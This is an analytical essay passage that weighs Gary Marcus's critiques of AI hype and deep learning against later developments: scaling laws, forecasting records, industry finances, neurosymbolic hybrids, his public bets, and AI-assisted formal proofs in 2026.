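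Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, made a bolder prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He told the audience that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then allowed that it might be ten, according to the remarks reprinted in Inside Story. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans also distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists, and one has held up better than the other.

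The prediction was partly right. Ten years later, Smithsonian Magazine reported that some AI tools interpret medical images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. But the advice was bad. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, and the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that there is now a "huge shortage". The average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and American training programmes offered a record number of places that year. *An Ongoing Partnership*, from the American College of Radiology, describes research that projects a workforce 20.9% larger by 2055 if radiologists keep leaving at the present rate.

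Hinton has since explained that he was speaking only of image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work alongside AI. But in that case his advice never followed from his prediction, because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A system could do it well and still be unable to replace radiologists. Asking the second of the six questions would have revealed this mistake.

Researchers have made this kind of mistake before. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls "with some embarrassment" a period in the 1990s when he and other speech researchers thought natural conversation with machines was "a few years away". They kept promising it for decades, but it took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

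Marcus worries about the consequences of overselling AI as well as the inaccuracy. In 2018 he feared another "AI winter", like the 1970s funding collapse after the Lighthill report, a British review that found AI too brittle and narrow to be of practical use. He thought executives who had invested heavily would be disappointed, and pointed to M, Facebook's general-purpose assistant, which the company had cut back to a few tasks such as calendar entries. He feared most that the field would keep refining one limited kind of model and neglect riskier ideas. Thais adds that people who overestimate a technology may expose the public to harm from it and write bad policy. In one small example of misplaced trust, a judge rebuked a lawyer for relying on ChatGPT's legal research.

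The AI winter has not come, and companies have put far more money into AI since 2018 than before, so more could be wasted. *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a January 2026 brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School, warns public services that adopting AI too early could leave them with costly tools that underperform.

### Did forecasters expect too much?

Marcus ended his 2019 essay by saying that AI was "further away than most people think". Evidence from the past two years points the other way. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd, who writes about AI and was more bullish than most, expected models to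 reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly so. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months. This partly supports Marcus, who accuses these leaders of talking up their products. But anyone who discounted their forecasts as heavily as he advised would have been further from the truth than someone who believed them. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the mathematical progress, Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy."

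"Almost everyone" is a slight overstatement. Epoch AI, a research group, checked a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found the median about right on most benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Todd's result also doesn't address the complaint about Breakout, because correctly predicting a benchmark score doesn't show whether the system has concepts. Todd agrees that AI has not had large effects on employment and economic output, which is what he and most forecasters expected. Someone who said in 2025 that AI would soon transform the whole economy was overselling it, even if they were right about the mathematics.

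### Profits and understanding

Since 2023 Marcus has argued much of his case against hype in his Substack newsletter, increasingly on financial grounds. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, Marcus (2023) argued that if engineers can't fix hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, generative AI probably won't earn a trillion dollars a year. If it doesn't, he wrote, it probably won't have the impact people expect, and governments should stop building policy around it. He worried in particular that the United States was putting off consumer protection and raising tensions with China "over a mirage".

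Marcus estimated from rumours that the industry's revenue at the time was in the hundreds of millions of dollars. He allowed that it could grow a thousandfold, but called that "mighty speculative". By July 2026, by the count Todd uses, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were taking in a combined $100 billion a year, a rise of between a hundredfold and a thousandfold in three years. The post was badly wrong about revenue. Marcus correctly expected programmers to keep using the tools, but he also expected many other customers to become discouraged.

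That doesn't mean the companies make money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) argues that they all use similar methods on similar data, so none can keep a lead, prices fall and profits "remain elusive". He also made this argument in 2023, soon after the first post, and it has held up better. He says no leading AI company has been demonstrably profitable, except Anthropic in a single quarter. He admits that high valuations lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected" and that the models' reliability is arguably improving, though perhaps too slowly to justify the investment.

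Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) declared that the bubble had popped. In six months, shares in Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had fallen 29%, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%. Anthropic had hoped to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion, but Marcus thought it would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. That would still be about fifty times the $29 billion valuation he had doubted OpenAI could justify in 2023. He blamed the fall partly on the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had been financing many of Nvidia's customers, and partly on the midterm elections.

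None of this is evidence about whether the models understand anything. A company can lose money on an excellent product if competitors sell the same thing for less, and it can make money from a product that understands nothing. In 2023 the prediction that unreliable models would not find buyers linked the financial argument to the one about understanding. The models did find buyers, and the financial argument now rests mainly on costs and competition. If the bubble has popped, Marcus was right about investors, which gives some support to his view of hype but none to his view of deep learning.

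### Overhyped and dangerous

In 2018 Marcus thought apocalyptic fears about AI still belonged to science fiction. By the autumn of 2026 he was warning about its dangers on television. He called for more than self-regulation on the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). A week later he warned that AI would cost lives and that the White House's safety frameworks were not enough either (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

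Doubting that AI understands is consistent with warning that it is dangerous, though people sometimes see a contradiction. A system can do harm without understanding anything. Hype itself causes some of the harm when it leads people to trust an unreliable system with work it can't do. Other harms need only fluent text or convincing pictures. A phishing email, for example, works if the recipient believes it, whatever the model that wrote it understands. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists phishing, disinformation and fake pornography of real people, and weighs them against economic benefits that, he argues, are mostly failing to appear.

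The same list includes the wave of computer break-ins that some people called "Black October", which is harder to reconcile with Marcus's charge of hype. Breaking into a well-defended network takes real skill, and it is clear whether an attack has worked. If AI made those attacks possible, its promoters were right about its hacking ability, at least. Marcus can't consistently count the break-ins among AI's dangers and treat reports of that ability as hype, though he can still argue that the skill is narrow and involves no understanding.

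## Did deep learning hit a wall, and were hybrid systems the way past it?

In March 2022 Nautilus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Marcus later called his "most infamous article". It attacks the idea that AI will keep getting smarter as long as companies make their models bigger. That idea owed much to a finding from 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They measured a language model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next, and found that it fell very regularly as models grew:

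L(N) ∝ N^(−0.076)

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network. A model ten times as large has a loss about 16% lower, if it also gets enough data and computing power. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws.

Marcus objected that getting better at predicting words is not the same as getting better at comprehension. He added that the scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", a more cautious claim than his essay's title. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere, working on models larger than GPT-3, had found that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and researchers at Google had concluded that bigger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

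Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, for four reasons. First, people have recorded most of their knowledge, from recipes to history, in symbols, and he thought it foolhardy to make a network relearn it all. Second, deep learning struggled even with arithmetic. Third, symbols were better for reasoning through complicated scenarios, relating parts to wholes, querying databases and formally verifying that a system works. Fourth, a hybrid might be easier to inspect than an opaque network. The first reason is now the weakest, because language models learn recipes and history from the same text they learn grammar from.

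Marcus's main evidence was NetHack, a game from 1987 that generates a new dungeon every time, so players can't memorise it. In a competition in late 2021, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1. The result supports rules but not hybrids, because the winner didn't learn anything and relied on knowledge of the game that its programmers had put in. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is better evidence for hybrids. Its neural networks suggest moves and judge positions, while a tree search, a symbolic method from the 1950s, works through the possible replies.

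Neither program looks much like the design Marcus had proposed in *The Next Decade in AI*, which has a hybrid architecture, a large store of knowledge (much of it abstract or causal), and a way of reasoning over it. The design centres on cognitive models, the internal models of a situation that Marcus thinks understanding requires. For the story about Chloe and the cat, the system would record that Chloe had seen the cat, and could then look this up to answer the question.

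### Built in or learned?

Hinton has been the fiercest opponent of this programme. By Marcus's account, he told a workshop in 2015 that symbols were like the ether, the medium that physicists once thought light needed to travel through. On this view, patterns of activity in a network might do all the processing between the words people take in and the words they produce, and we may assume that symbols are involved because the input and output are words. Marcus noticed that the network Hinton proposed at the workshop seemed to implement a stack, a standard symbolic structure. Hinton later told European leaders that putting more money into symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake".

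LeCun's position is easier to defend. He accepts that human-like AI has to manipulate symbols, but thinks machines can learn to do so from experience, as people learn algebra at school. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, argued something similar when he debated Marcus in Montreal in December 2019. He also wanted machines that reason deliberately, step by step, but he expected better network designs and training to produce this without a classical symbolic engine. Marcus's dispute with LeCun and Bengio is therefore over whether engineers must build the machinery for manipulating symbols or training can create it.

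Alexander made the case for scale in June 2022, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, GPT-3 had about a hundred billion, and the human brain has a hundred trillion, by an estimate he calls "irresponsible". By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and could reason a little, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and did noticeably better. Alexander couldn't see how anyone could infer from this that a brain-sized network would fail.

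Alexander also doubted that a model of the world is a separate component that a mind either has or lacks. When he put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, she got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and her mistakes presumably didn't mean she lacked such a component. He suggested that pattern-matching may gradually become world-modelling as capacity grows. One child is a small sample, and Alexander was only about 50% confident in the theory, but he objected that Marcus wrote as if the evidence had already ruled it out.

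In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied that he had never claimed to have proof, only evidence that the field should try something else. He cited a study of language models with 442 authors, which had concluded that some abilities would need new approaches "rather than scale alone", and noted that LeCun agreed. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that it needs symbol manipulation at 80%. He gave Alexander's figures as 60% and 34%.

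Alexander thought it 90% likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible and resourceful as people, would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3. He put the chance of this happening without any deliberate neurosymbolic addition at 66%. That leaves 24% for a descendant with such an addition and 10% for everything else, so his estimates imply a chance of at least 24% and at most 34% that AGI would use Marcus's remedy.

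Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if a GPT-10 that was "just like GPT-3", only bigger, could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films.

### The record since 2022

No company has built that model, because they all changed more than the size. GPT-4, in 2023, was a large step forward, and a year later Marcus called the progress since his essay "obvious and immense". Progress then slowed for a time. In December 2024 Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, summarised an essay on whether AI progress was slowing down. According to the summary, no laboratory had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4, and many people were saying that model scaling was dead and would be replaced by "inference scaling", which means letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

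OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. Developers train such models by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, and the models learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps. The results don't look like a wall. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

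These are mostly software tasks, and a 50% success rate is a low standard for anyone who cares about reliability as much as Marcus does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, horizons on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas will be years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%.

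In his 2024 review of the essay, Marcus wrote that it was about "obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling wouldn't be enough", and that he would change little beyond the examples and a slightly softer title. He said the same in an interview with Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, and in a New York Times article that Mind Matters (2025) quotes.

The 2022 text only partly supports him. In it, Marcus does say that deep learning will turn out to be "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI, and he brings up general intelligence when he argues for hybrids. But the subtitle is about what AI would need "to make real progress", and he suggests that returns were already diminishing on reasoning and common sense. Models have improved enormously at both since then. The lull of 2024 gives some support to his doubts about relying on size alone, but it doesn't show that still larger models would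 have failed, since developers found a new, cheaper way to improve the same kind of network through training.

### The bets

Marcus has offered to put money on his forecasts. After Elon Musk said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a $100,000 bet. He listed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

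- follow a film and explain what is going on
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- convert any published proof into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed three of them. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that others had raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk did not reply. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. The end of 2025 passed without such a system. Marcus also accepted two of Alexander's predictions as bets, that AGI will arrive without a neurosymbolic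 turn and that it will arrive without any paradigm shift. Neither bet can be settled until people agree that AGI exists.

Marcus's only bet with a deadline and a willing opponent is against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when they made it. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. Three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. For Brundage to win, AI must do at least one of these three, even if it does the other seven tasks.

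In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Metaculus also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. By these forecasts, Marcus was likely to beat Brundage but would probably have lost to Musk.

Converting proofs is on both lists. Marcus and Brundage put it among the tasks at the limit of what the most proficient people can do, and later narrowed it to twenty papers that rest on mathematics already in formal libraries. Proof conversion may be the clearest success so far. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model wrote out a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language, in 11 days, according to 新智元's *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判：两千年英雄史彻底落幕* (2026), a Chinese report on AI and mathematics. A model that can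 do this is probably not far from passing the twenty-paper test, though that test is a different task.

### Do tools and checkers make a hybrid?

Marcus argues that recent successes have come from the hybrid systems he recommended. In 2024 he included among these retrieval, which looks up documents for a model to use, and AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that solves geometry problems. In the interview he added AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The same reasoning would cover a chatbot that writes and runs code, or one that checks its proofs in Lean.

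These systems use symbols in different places. AlphaGo's tree search is part of the player and helps choose every move. A chatbot that runs code is calling a tool, and the network controls when to call it and how to use the result. Lean is a checker that accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules but doesn't suggest what to try next. Developers can use it to reward valid proofs during training, to send back errors while a model is working, or only to check the proof at the end.

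Marcus's 2020 design called for symbols inside the system, as in AlphaGo, and today's leading language models are not known to contain anything like the cognitive models he proposed. But he deserves credit for predicting their use of tools. In June 2022 he wrote that he would feel "particularly vindicated" if language models became one component of a larger system with bridges to traditional symbolic tools. His example was MRKL, from the company AI21, in which a language model sends questions to programs such as calculators, as chatbots now routinely do.

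Marcus has a weaker claim to have anticipated the use of formal checkers. His 2022 essay lists formal verification among the advantages of symbols, but for safety and microchip design, not as a way to train networks. He says that in 2024 he predicted that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He was right about where AI would improve, but that leaves open how much of the work the network does.

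When a network writes a Lean proof, it does most of the reasoning, since it has to come up with lines that obey exact rules about variables. A model that does this at length has learned to manipulate symbols, as LeCun and Bengio said networks could. Even a participant in the discussion of *Some arguments against strong scaling* who is sceptical of scaling grants that attention mechanisms and written-out reasoning bring networks "much closer" to reasoning with variables. Marcus was right that people would want symbolic machinery before they trusted the results. But he also expected the reasoning itself to need it, and the proofs are evidence against that.

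### The proofs of autumn 2026

The strength of this evidence depends on how the models worked, which OpenAI hasn't fully explained. On 6 October 2026 it released 706 mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that the company had said almost nothing about its procedure, the training data or the rate of failure. He asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. The release might be a real step towards AGI, he wrote, or just "a clever leveraging of Lean". His questions don't cast doubt on the proofs, but they matter because a model that gets a proof right first time is doing something different from one that sends Lean thousands of bad drafts.

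Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had used the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

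In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and thought current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's own statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports Marcus. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he credits Claude with a step that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. His account calls for some caution because he works for the company that makes Claude, though few mathematicians would lightly give away credit for this theorem. His timeline is also shorter than the months Marcus described, running only from 6 October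 to 16 November.

Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else. The comparison is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers everyday questions. The tools around Claude are specialised, however. Marcus points to Lean and to mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years and that has no equivalent in medicine or business.

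Williams leaves open whether the ability will spread, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. If he is right, AI could still do a great deal within Marcus's limit, because programs and many experiments in AI research can be tested by running them.

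Some people have lost patience with such caveats. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), a post from September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accuses sceptics in general of a "neverending shell game": they deny that AI will do something, say once it has happened that nobody ever doubted it, and then name the next thing. Christian Szegedy, a co-founder of xAI, writes that anyone who stakes their identity on "AI can't do X" is building on sand, according to 新智元. When Szegedy said in 2024 that he expected superhuman AI mathematicians by 2026, Marcus replied that he was less optimistic.

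Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, had already defended Marcus and Davis against a similar complaint in the days of GPT-3. He argued that it makes no sense for scientists to fix a single benchmark permanently, because they need sharper tests as they learn more. That is a reasonable defence of asking new questions about understanding, but it works less well for forecasts, which are useful only if their terms stay fixed. Marcus's own record is mixed. He doubted progress in fields without checkable answers before the proofs appeared, so he didn't invent those doubts to explain the proofs away. But two years after challenging Musk, he added the condition that a single system must manage all three tasks. He can't do that to Brundage, because the judges will have the final say.
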